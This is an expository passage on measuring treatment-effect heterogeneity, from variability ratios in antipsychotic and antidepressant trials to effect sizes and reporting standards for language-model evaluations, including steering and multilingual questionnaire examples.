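Psychiatrists wanted to know whether antipsychotics work better for some people with schizophrenia than for others, so they compared the spread of outcomes on drugs and on placebo in tens of thousands of patients. Patients on the same drug improve by very different amounts, but so do patients on placebo, because symptoms fluctuate and some people get better anyway. If a drug helped some patients much more than others, one might expect outcomes to vary more on the drug than on placebo.

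Winkelbeiner, Leucht and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of differences in individual treatment response in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, tested whether antipsychotics increased the variation in patients' outcomes across 52 double-blind trials with 15,360 patients. They compared changes in scores on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which clinicians rate 30 symptoms. The SD of these changes on the drugs was 0.97 times the SD on placebo (95% interval 0.95 to 0.99). Since the drugs had not widened the spread, the researchers concluded that it is reasonable to assume the average effect for each patient, although they could not rule out subgroups that respond differently.

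Method B in the opening example raised the average warmth by 1.5 points and left the SD at 1. Applying the same reasoning to B doesn't show that it makes every output 1.5 points warmer, for reasons given in later work on the drug trials.

### The log variability ratio

Nakagawa, Poulin and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of variation*, give the standard formula for comparing two spreads:

lnVR = ln(s₁/s₀) + 1/[2(n₁ − 1)] − 1/[2(n₀ − 1)]

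Taking the logarithm puts a doubling and a halving of the spread at equal distances from zero. The log of a sample SD is too low on average, especially when there are few scores, and the last two terms correct this bias. The corrections cancel if the groups are the same size. With 20 baseline outputs and 200 treated ones, they lower the estimated ratio by about 2%.

The sampling variance of the estimate is

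1/[2(n₁ − 1)] + 1/[2(n₀ − 1)]

and its square root is the standard error. Method A raised the SD from 1 to 2.5. With 100 outputs in each condition, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 2.1 to 3.0. GPT-3.5's economic score on the political questionnaire had almost the same ratio between Spanish and English, 2.53, but with four runs per language the interval runs from 0.8 to 7.8. Those runs can't show whether the spread changed at all. To distinguish a ratio of 0.97 from 1, a study would need about 4,100 scores per group. These intervals assume roughly normal scores and are only approximate for very small samples.

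Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, suggest treating a ratio of about 1.2 as small, 2.0 as medium and 2.6 as large. They took these values from the heights of American girls and women of different ages, so the benchmarks are at least as arbitrary as the usual labels for differences in averages.

### Spread relative to the average

Sometimes the spread grows simply because the average does. Suppose a model's answers average 100 words with an SD of 20, and a new prompt doubles the length of every answer. The SD doubles to 40, but the answers are no more varied relative to their length. For such cases, Nakagawa and colleagues propose the log coefficient of variation ratio:

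lnCVR = ln[(s₁/M₁)/(s₀/M₀)] + 1/[2(n₁ − 1)] − 1/[2(n₀ − 1)]

where M₁ and M₀ are the treated and baseline averages. Here it is zero. The measure works well if the SD is proportional to the average and the scale has a true zero, as word counts do.

Like harmonised spread, the coefficient of variation is meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Suppose an average rating rises from 3 to 5 and the SD from 1 to 1.8 on a scale labelled 1 to 7. The coefficient of variation rises by 8%. If the same scale is labelled 0 to 6, the averages become 2 and 4, and the coefficient falls by 10%.

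This problem led to a retraction in research on antidepressants. In *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants*, Maslej, Furukawa and colleagues (2020) reported 14% more variability on the drugs than on placebo in 87 trials. The journal's editors later retracted the paper and called the use of coefficient of variation ratios "an incorrect analysis", according to the website Mad in America. The corrected version (2021) covers 91 trials and gives a ratio of SDs of 1.02, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.05.

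Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, used the same dataset but kept only the 169 placebo-controlled trials that reported the change in depression scores from the start of treatment. Their coefficient of variation ratio was 0.82, which would mean 18% less variability on the drugs. The two results probably have opposite directions because Maslej and colleagues used the scores at the end of treatment.

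*Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) gives an illustrative trial in which patients start at an average of 25 points and finish at 12.5 on the drug and 14.5 on placebo, with an SD of 8 in both groups. The coefficient of variation ratio for the final scores is 14.5/12.5, or 1.16. The average improvements are 12.5 and 10.5 points, so if their SDs are also equal, the ratio for the changes is 10.5/12.5, or 0.84. Patients on the drug therefore look 16% more varied than those on placebo when measured by final score and 16% less varied when measured by improvement, although the drug did not affect the spread.

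Volkmann and colleagues also checked how closely the SD follows the average in these trials. If the two were proportional, a plot of one against the other on log scales would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.10, so the plain ratio of SDs, which assumes a slope of 0, fit these trials much better than a ratio that assumes proportionality. The plain ratio was 1.01.

### Equal spread with unequal effects

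Let Y₀ be a patient's outcome on placebo and D the drug's effect on that patient. The outcome on the drug is Y₁ = Y₀ + D, and its variance is

Var(Y₁) = Var(Y₀) + Var(D) + 2Cov(Y₀, D)

The covariance, Cov(Y₀, D), is negative if patients who would do better on placebo gain less from the drug. Suppose the placebo variance is 1, the variance of the effects is 0.36 and the covariance is −0.18. The variance on the drug is then

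1 + 0.36 − 0.36 = 1

The spread hasn't changed, but the drug's effects on individual patients have an SD of 0.6. If those effects are normally distributed around an average of 0.5, about a fifth of patients do worse on the drug than they would have on placebo.

A trial can't measure the covariance directly, because each patient's outcome is known under only one treatment. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio Effect Size Statistic* (Volkmann, 2020) uses the fact that a correlation must lie between −1 and 1 to set limits on the SD of the effects. It must be at least the difference between the two groups' SDs and at most their sum. If both groups' SDs are 1, the SD of the effects could be anywhere from 0 to 2.

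Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022) argue in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* that a ratio near 1 is compatible with many levels of benefit from matching treatments to patients. They therefore reject some psychiatrists' argument that such a ratio means matching would help little. They add that varied effects don't guarantee a benefit from matching either. For example, if a drug's effects average 2 points with an SD of 0.5, almost everyone should take it.

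Unequal spread is more informative because adding the same number of points to every outcome leaves the SD unchanged. A real change in spread therefore rules out a constant effect in points, though the effect could still be constant in another sense, such as a 20% increase for everyone. If the true ratio of the treated SD to the placebo SD is 0.97 for antipsychotics, their effects must vary at least a little, contrary to what Winkelbeiner and colleagues suggested. The covariance between the effects and outcomes without treatment must also be negative, a point that *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) credits to Raudenbush and Bloom. But the SD of the effects could be anywhere from 3% to 197% of the placebo SD. *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) likewise concludes that trial data can reveal that effects vary, but that estimating how much requires an untestable assumption about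 how they relate to outcomes without treatment.

### How much do antipsychotic effects vary?

McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, tried to estimate the missing relationship. An earlier analysis of the same 66 trials, with 17,202 patients, had also found slightly less variation on the drugs. They rearranged the variance formula to give the SD of the effects:

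s_D = s₀[√(VR² − 1 + ρ²) − ρ]

Here VR is the ratio of SDs, and ρ is the correlation between a patient's improvement on placebo and the drug's effect on that patient. Three ways of estimating ρ gave −0.62, −0.39 and −0.32. Even the weakest correlation, −0.32, implies that the drug's effects have an SD of 13.5 PANSS points around an average benefit of 8.6. If the effects follow a normal curve, a quarter of patients improve by at least 17.7 points more than they would on placebo, and another quarter do at least 0.5 points worse than they would on placebo. With −0.62, the SD rises to 23.3 points.

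These estimates depend heavily on ρ, and two of the three values of ρ are probably too negative. The figure of −0.62 comes from patients who took placebo and then switched to a drug. The researchers counted the change before the switch as the placebo response and the change after it as the drug's effect, so both use the score at the switch. A patient who happened to have a good day at the switch would seem to have responded well to placebo and poorly to the drug. If the scores at the start, the switch and the end were independent random noise with equal variance, the correlation between the two changes would be −0.5.

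The figure of −0.39, from a comparison across trials, has a similar flaw, because it uses each trial's placebo average to calculate both the placebo response and the drug's effect. The figure of −0.32 avoids this flaw but reflects only the part of the drug's effect that age, gender and initial severity predict. McCutcheon and colleagues see no reason for a bias towards negative values in any of their methods. They also argue that a negative correlation is likely, since a patient who improves greatly on placebo has little room to improve further on a drug.

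The formula has a further problem when VR is below 1 and ρ is negative. Volkmann shows that two values of s_D, the SD of the effects, can then fit the same data. With a VR of 0.97 and a ρ of −0.32, s_D could be 0.53 or 0.11 times the placebo SD. McCutcheon and colleagues' formula gives only the larger value, so even if their correlation is right, the effects could vary far less than they report.

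Siegel, Zhong and colleagues (2024), most of them at the drug company Sumitomo Pharma America, compared whole distributions instead of SDs in *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*. They ranked the patients in each group by improvement and measured the gap between drug and placebo at each percentile. If the drug had the same effect on every patient, the gap would be the same at every percentile, apart from chance. They found no sign of varying effects in three antipsychotic trials. But the gaps did vary in a trial of venlafaxine for depression and two trials of dasotraline for binge eating, even though the SDs on drug and placebo were nearly equal.

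This method can detect changes in shape that the SD misses, but it can't prove that effects are constant. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.36, if the outcomes and effects are jointly normal, the drug group's distribution is the placebo group's shifted by the average effect, so the gap is the same at every percentile. The evidence on symptoms is consistent with either nearly constant antipsychotic effects or considerable variation in them. For side effects, the spread does change. *Examining Side Effect Variability of Antipsychotic Treatment in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2021) reports more variation on antipsychotics than on placebo.

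### Ceilings and measurement error

The upper limit of a scale can reduce the spread and make equal effects look unequal. Suppose five prompts have warmth scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale that stops at 7, and steering would add 2 points to each if the scale had no upper limit. The new scores are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7. The SD falls from 1.58 to 0.89, and the measured effects are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0. These effects have a negative covariance with the baseline scores because of the scale's limit, not because the prompts respond differently to steering.

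A scale's fixed endpoints also restrict how much the effects can vary, and Galanter and colleagues give tighter bounds than Volkmann's for such scales. Attack B in the jailbreak example raised the unsafe rate from 30% to 45%. If each response counts as 0 or 1, the SD of the effects can be at most 0.96 under Volkmann's limit and 0.85 under the tighter one. The SD reaches 0.85 if, in every hundred responses, all 30 unsafe ones become safe and 45 of the 70 safe ones become unsafe.

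Random measurement error usually pulls the ratio of SDs towards 1, because it adds variance to both groups. If an intervention doubles the true variance from 1 to 2, the true ratio is 1.41. Measurement error with a variance of 1 in each group lowers the observed ratio to √(3/2), or 1.22. But an intervention can also change the error. If it makes answers harder to score consistently, the measured spread can grow even though the intervention has the same effect on every answer.

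### Running the same prompt many times

A crossover trial, in which each patient takes the drug and the placebo in turn, comes closer to measuring individual effects. But one round isn't enough, because a patient's symptoms may change between the two periods for unrelated reasons. Munkholm and colleagues explain that only a repeated crossover can separate lasting differences between patients from these fluctuations. Such trials take a long time, and the first treatment may affect later periods.

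A test on a language model avoids most of these difficulties. Each prompt can start a fresh conversation, so nothing carries over, and an evaluator can run it many times with and without the intervention. The effect on a prompt is its average treated score minus its average baseline score. These measured effects vary partly because of run-to-run noise, which the repeated runs make it possible to subtract:

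variance of true effects = variance of measured effects − average of (s₀ᵢ² + s₁ᵢ²)/K

Here s₀ᵢ and s₁ᵢ are the SDs of the answers to prompt *i* in the two conditions, and K is the number of runs in each. Estimating the SDs requires K to be at least two. A negative result means the test found no variation in effects beyond the noise.

The table shows why the subtraction matters when evaluators count the prompts that an intervention moves the wrong way. Its values are calculated assuming an average effect of 0.5, normally distributed effects and noise, and an SD of 0.6 between answers to the same prompt, as in the opening example.

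| Runs per condition | Apparent wrong-way share if every effect is 0.5 | Apparent wrong-way share if effects have an SD of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 22% |
| 50 | almost none | 21% |
| True share | 0% | 20% |

With one run per condition, an intervention that helps every prompt equally looks almost the same as one that backfires on a fifth of them, but the difference is obvious with ten runs.

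Estimates for single prompts also need an adjustment for noise, because the most extreme ones are usually partly due to luck. A common method moves each estimate towards the average effect. It keeps a share of the estimate's distance from the average, equal to the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the measured ones. Suppose the average effect is 0.5, the true effects have an SD of 0.6, and one prompt's measured effect is −0.4. With one run per condition, the share is a third and the adjusted estimate is +0.2. With ten runs, the share is 83% and the adjusted estimate is −0.25. The chance that the intervention backfired on this prompt is about 34% in the first case and 85% in the second, so even ten runs leave some doubt.

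Repeated runs also let an evaluator estimate fairly whether the effect depends on a prompt's baseline score. Using the same baseline answer to measure both the baseline score and the change would repeat the flaw in the antipsychotic study. In the opening example, single answers would produce a correlation of −0.42 between baseline score and change even if the effect were the same for every prompt. An evaluator can avoid this by using half of the baseline runs to measure the baseline score and the other half to calculate the change.

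For a model, a wider spread doesn't necessarily mean that the effect differs between prompts. Method A raised the total SD from 1 to 2.5, which two different changes could explain. Steering might add exactly 2 points to every prompt's average while raising the SD between answers to the same prompt from 0.6 to 2.37. Or that SD might stay at 0.6 while the SD between prompts' averages rises from 0.8 to 2.43, in which case the effects on prompts must have an SD of at least 1.63. Any prompt could produce a very cold answer in the first case, whereas in the second the coldest answers would mostly come from the same prompts, which an evaluator could identify.

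Running the test more times doesn't remove errors caused by a scale's limits or by an AI judge that consistently misreads the steered answers to a prompt.

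## How to report a change in average and a change in spread

Readers can calculate most of the effect sizes discussed so far if a paper reports the average, SD and number of scores for both conditions. Many papers omit some of these. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring and found 28 reports of results on common fairness measures, 21 of which gave only a single figure with no measure of variability.

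### What to report

A report on an intervention should include at least these eight items:

1. the average score in each condition
2. the SD in each condition
3. the number of scores in each condition, including any that failed
4. what the scores vary across, such as runs, prompts, models or people
5. the decoding settings, such as temperature
6. the raw difference, with a 95% interval
7. one standardized effect, with a denominator chosen before seeing the results
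8. the log variability ratio, with a 95% interval

The averages and the raw difference keep readers from mistaking a consistent change for a large one. Caldwell and Vigotsky advise researchers to interpret effects in raw units where possible. They also warn against publishing only percentage changes, because readers can't convert an effect size based on percentages back to one based on raw scores. Both averages are necessary because they show how much further the score could move. On a scale of 1 to 7, rises from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7 are both 2 points, but only the first leaves room for a further increase.

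Readers can't tell from a single pooled SD whether the intervention changed the spread. Reporting the SD for each condition also makes mistakes easier to spot. If Dwivedi and Soni had printed an SD of about 0.03 beside the averages used to calculate their effect of 10.98, readers might have asked what that SD measured. The same check would help with their effects of 8.1 and 5.3, for two models that did worse with examples in the prompt.

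Authors also need to label the SD, because some papers report a standard error (the uncertainty in an average) in its place. With 100 independent outputs, the standard error is a tenth of the SD, so mistaking it for the SD makes the effect size ten times too large. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reprints the checklist guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, under which authors should state whether an error bar shows the SD or the standard error and which source of variation it covers.

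The source of the variation can matter even more. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) scored four models out of 100 on questions in several languages. Each model's average score had an SD of 5 to 12 points across languages, but typically only 0.4 to 0.8 points across repeated samples of its answers. The SD across languages was 7 to 27 times the SD across samples, depending on the model.

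The width of the intervals and the weights in a pooled SD depend on the number of scores. A report should also give the number of failed attempts, because they may be more common in one condition. In the political questionnaire study, Levy Yeyati and colleagues completed 3,712 of 3,720 planned calls, and all eight failures involved Mistral.

Reporting the decoding settings helps readers tell whether a narrow spread comes from the model or from a low temperature. The SDs are still needed, because answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example when a provider processes requests in batches. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. A report on such a model should state that the temperature could not be set.

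The interval for a raw difference must also match the claim being made. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends that "the unit of resampling should follow the unit of variation". Repeating the same prompts shows how much a model's answers vary, but a claim about prompts in general needs an interval that accounts for which prompts were chosen.

Naming the denominator in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing the one that gives the most impressive result. The report should also justify the choice. Kocielnik and colleagues justified theirs in their steering study with a plot showing that models with a larger random-direction spread also had a larger spread of steering effects, except on the DOSPERT questionnaire.

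The log variability ratio shows how much the intervention changed the spread, and its interval shows whether that change could be due to chance. The ratio also helps readers tell whether an effect measured in treated-group SDs is small because the average barely moved or because the scores spread out.

If both conditions use the same prompts, the report should include the correlation between baseline and treated scores, which readers need to calculate a paired effect size. Caldwell and Vigotsky recommend publishing the full data or, failing that, detailed summaries that include this correlation.

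### The questionnaire in English and Spanish

The table applies the list to the economic scores of the two models whose results changed most in Spanish. The SDs are across four runs of the questionnaire in each language. All runs used a temperature of 0.5, a five-token limit on answers and the provider's defaults for all other sampling settings.

| | GPT-3.5 | Mistral Large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average in English | −5.65 | −4.87 |
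| Average in Spanish | −3.53 | −6.59 |
| SD in English | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| SD in Spanish | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Raw difference | +2.13 | −1.72 |
| 95% interval, repeated runs | 1.07 to 3.18 | −2.10 to −1.33 |
| 95% interval, choice of statements | 0.22 to 4.47 | −2.94 to −0.66 |
| Difference divided by spread between models | +4.2 | −3.4 |
| Log variability ratio | +0.93 | −1.37 |
| Approximate 95% interval | −0.20 to 2.06 | −2.50 to −0.24 |

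The intervals for repeated runs and for the log variability ratios are new calculations from the published variances. The standardized effect uses the spread between the five models in English as its denominator because the aim is to compare models. That denominator was not named in advance, so the effect is only an illustration.

Both log variability ratios have a standard error of 0.58, because each SD comes from four runs and so has a relative error of about 41%. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) notes that even eight runs leave an error of about 27%.

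Only Mistral's interval excludes zero, and that result is fragile. With four runs per language, this approximate interval misses the true value about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, even if the scores are normally distributed. An exact interval, based on the distribution of the ratio of two sample variances, runs from −0.44 to 2.30 for GPT-3.5 and from −2.75 to −0.02 for Mistral. If one more of Mistral's Spanish runs had differed by a single scoring step, its exact interval would have included zero.

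Multiple comparisons are also a problem. Comparing English with Spanish gives ten log variability ratios, one for each of the five models on each of the two axes. Nine are defined, and only Mistral's economic ratio has an interval that excludes zero. If language had no effect on spread, at least one of nine independent 95% intervals would still exclude zero 37% of the time.

The undefined ratio is GPT-4o's on the economic axis, because its SD fell from 0.375 in English to zero in Spanish. If one Spanish run had differed from the others by the smallest possible scoring step, the log variability ratio would have been −1.79, further from zero than Mistral's. Leaving out undefined ratios could therefore hide the largest narrowing in the data. A report should give the zero SD and the size of the smallest scoring step.

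More runs could settle whether GPT-3.5's answers really vary more in Spanish. Seven runs per language would be enough if the measured SDs kept the same ratio, but they could easily come out closer together by chance. To have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero, a study would need about 11 runs per language if the true ratio is 2.5, or about 50 if it is only 1.5.

The economic score uses only 18 of the 62 statements, so eleven runs would need 11 × 18 × 2 = 396 calls, about a tenth of the number in the original study. All eleven should be new runs, because someone who keeps adding runs until the interval excludes zero will find a change too often.

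### Measures of the whole distribution

If scores form two clusters or pile up at the end of a scale, an average and an SD can't fully describe them, but a histogram or a few further measures can. The table gives three of these measures for the invented steering methods, assuming normally distributed scores. Method A raised average warmth from 3 to 5 and the SD from 1 to 2.5, while method B raised the average to 4.5 and left the SD at 1.

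| Measure | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a steered output is warmer than a baseline one | 77% | 86% |
| Share of outputs above 8 | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Change at the 5th percentile | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Change at the median | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Change at the 95th percentile | +4.5 | +1.5 |

The chance in the first row is called the probability of superiority. For normal scores, it is

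Φ[(M₁ − M₀)/√(s₀² + s₁²)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. With real outputs, an evaluator can compare every treated output with every baseline one and count ties as half, which requires no assumption about the curve.

B has the higher probability of superiority, but A produces far more outputs above 8. The two measures can disagree because probability of superiority counts only which output is warmer, not by how much. An output that scores 6 is already warmer than 99.9% of baseline outputs, so raising its score to 9 hardly changes the probability of superiority, but it moves the output past the threshold. A's wide spread also produces many cold outputs, which lower its probability of superiority without reducing the number of very warm ones.

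Which method looks riskier can depend on the threshold. Method A has a larger share of outputs than method B above any threshold higher than 4.17, but a smaller share above any lower threshold. An evaluator should therefore set the threshold before the test, based on the level at which outputs become harmful.

The probability of superiority also can't exceed 100%. In the questionnaire data, the averages are so far apart relative to the SDs that the formula gives more than 99% for both GPT-3.5 and Mistral (with the direction reversed for Mistral), so it can't show which model moved further.

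A quantile difference compares the treated and baseline scores at the same percentile. For example, an evaluator sorts each set of outputs by score and subtracts the baseline 5th percentile from the treated 5th percentile. In the table, method A makes the coldest outputs colder and the warmest ones much warmer, while method B shifts the whole distribution by the same amount. These differences don't show how the score for each prompt changed, since the prompts with the coldest answers may be different after steering.

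An evaluator needs to measure each prompt separately to find the share that an intervention moves the wrong way, because the averages and SDs alone can't determine it. If method B leaves the SD between prompts at 0.8, its effects on individual prompts could be identical, or they could have an SD of up to 1.6. If the effects are normally distributed, between 0% and 17% of prompts would become colder. For method A, the share is between 0% and 11% if all the extra spread is between answers to the same prompt, and between 11% and 27% if it is all between prompts. The evaluator also needs to run each prompt repeatedly to separate real reversals from noise, as with the estimates of individual effects in the drug trials.

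For paired data, Caldwell and Vigotsky recommend reporting the chance that a randomly chosen individual improves, and they cite evidence that readers understand this more easily than a paired effect size. In their two examples, the chance is over 99% for an effect size of 11.62 and about 60% for one of 0.25.

Estimating how often a model produces rare outputs requires a large sample. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* recommends at least 50 samples to capture the width of a model's output distribution and the chance of a top-1% response. Fifty is too few to estimate that chance, because a sample of that size has only a 39% probability of including at least one top-1% response. An evaluator would need about 300 independent outputs without a single case to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

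### Checking whether the ranking holds

Researchers who rank interventions should repeat the ranking with every denominator that suits the question and state whether the order changes. For the questionnaire, they could write: "GPT-3.5 moved further than Mistral in points, and also relative to the between-model and baseline spreads, but Mistral moved further relative to the pooled and treated spreads."

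If one effect is larger than another when each is divided by its own baseline spread, and also when each is divided by its own treated spread, it will still be larger when each is divided by an average of the two, provided that both comparisons use the same weights. This holds for the simple average, the average variance, the geometric mean and, if the group sizes have the same ratio in both comparisons, the pooled spread. The order needs to be checked separately for raw differences and for effects that use an outside reference spread.

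Choi and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their finding that Gemini showed less gender bias than Claude and GPT. The models ranked in the same order on the main effect size, on one labelled "pooled" and on the raw gap. But such a check is convincing only if the labels are accurate, and the "pooled" figures for single facets were inconsistent with ordinary pooling. A report should therefore give the denominator beside each effect size.

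A ranking of models that stays the same with every denominator may still be due to chance. GPT-3.5 moved 0.41 points further than Mistral, but the standard error of that difference is 0.40, counting only run-to-run variation. Sälevä and colleagues recommend resampling the results many times and ranking the models each time to see how often the order changes. An evaluator could do this with each denominator.

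### Selective reporting and small samples

Reporting more measures could give evaluators more chances to pick a favourable one. The fixed list reduces this freedom when it comes to the choice of denominator. From both averages, both SDs and the counts, a reader can calculate the effect size using the baseline, treated, pooled or average SD, even if the evaluator highlighted only one of them.

Thresholds and percentiles are riskier, because readers can't recalculate them without the full data. An evaluator should choose them in advance, along with the main effect size. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes preregistration as best practice, with researchers documenting and approving their experiments and a draft report before they start work with the model.

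Preregistration is easier to evade in AI research than in a drug trial, because someone can run a cheap test privately, see the results and then register the plan that worked. Testing on new prompts makes evasion harder. The Network recommends separate items for exploration, for tuning the test and for the final results. An evaluator could use the first two sets to choose a denominator and a threshold, then report only results from the third. *GUIDE-LLM*, the full version of Feuerriegel and colleagues' checklist, also has researchers disclose whether they planned changes to their prompts or made them after seeing interim results.

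Small samples estimate spread poorly, which affects any effect size that divides by that spread as much as it affects the log variability ratio. GPT-3.5's effect of 7.7 baseline SDs and its log variability ratio both depend on the same four English runs. Leaving out the ratio would hide the uncertainty without making the effect size more precise.

With so few runs, the raw difference should be the main result. The report can still give both SDs and the interval for the log variability ratio, and state that the data don't show whether the spread changed. An interval that includes zero doesn't justify pooling the SDs as if they were equal, since the interval for GPT-3.5 also includes a sevenfold increase in the SD.

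### Existing guidance

Most guidance on AI evaluation statistics concerns the uncertainty in an average score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires a measure of this uncertainty, such as a confidence interval or standard error, and, for full credit, the number of runs. Its example reports an average of 47.3%, an SD of 8.2% and a best run of 68.8%. The best run used a more academic version of the prompt, so the SD may mix variation between runs with the effect of changing the prompt, which would make it a poor denominator for an effect size.

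*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% accuracy both on questions about small tables and on questions about logical arguments. On the table questions, their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more between questions. The paper's methods measure a model's accuracy, not the effect of an intervention on its behaviour.

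NIST also published a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026, with the same focus on capabilities. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had run each task five times, urges NIST to add the variance between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the distribution of failures by severity. These additions would reveal differences that an average hides, but none of them compares the spread with and without an intervention.

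The International Network's guidance covers decoding settings, repeated trials, uncertainty and worst-case statistics. It excludes the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so most of the political, bias, steering and jailbreak tests discussed earlier fall outside its scope.

Feuerriegel and colleagues developed their checklist for behavioural science studies through two rounds of voting, the second with 80 experts. Its 14 items include the exact model version, temperature, number of runs and prompts, but none covers effect sizes, SDs or intervals. The NeurIPS checklist does cover error bars. According to the instructions reprinted in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the conference rejects papers that omit the checklist, but a "no" answer is generally not grounds for rejection.

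Guidance from medicine and psychology is stronger on effect sizes. The handbook of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, uses Hedges' g with a pooled SD as its standardized mean difference. It also describes Glass's delta, but it doesn't make the change in spread a standard result to report. The American Psychological Association's standards for quantitative research call for averages, SDs, sample sizes, and effect sizes with intervals. Readers can calculate the log variability ratio from a paper that follows these standards, but the standards don't require authors to report it or to explain their choice of denominator. Neither was designed for language models, so an evaluator would have to add the decoding settings and specify whether the SD is across runs, prompts or models.
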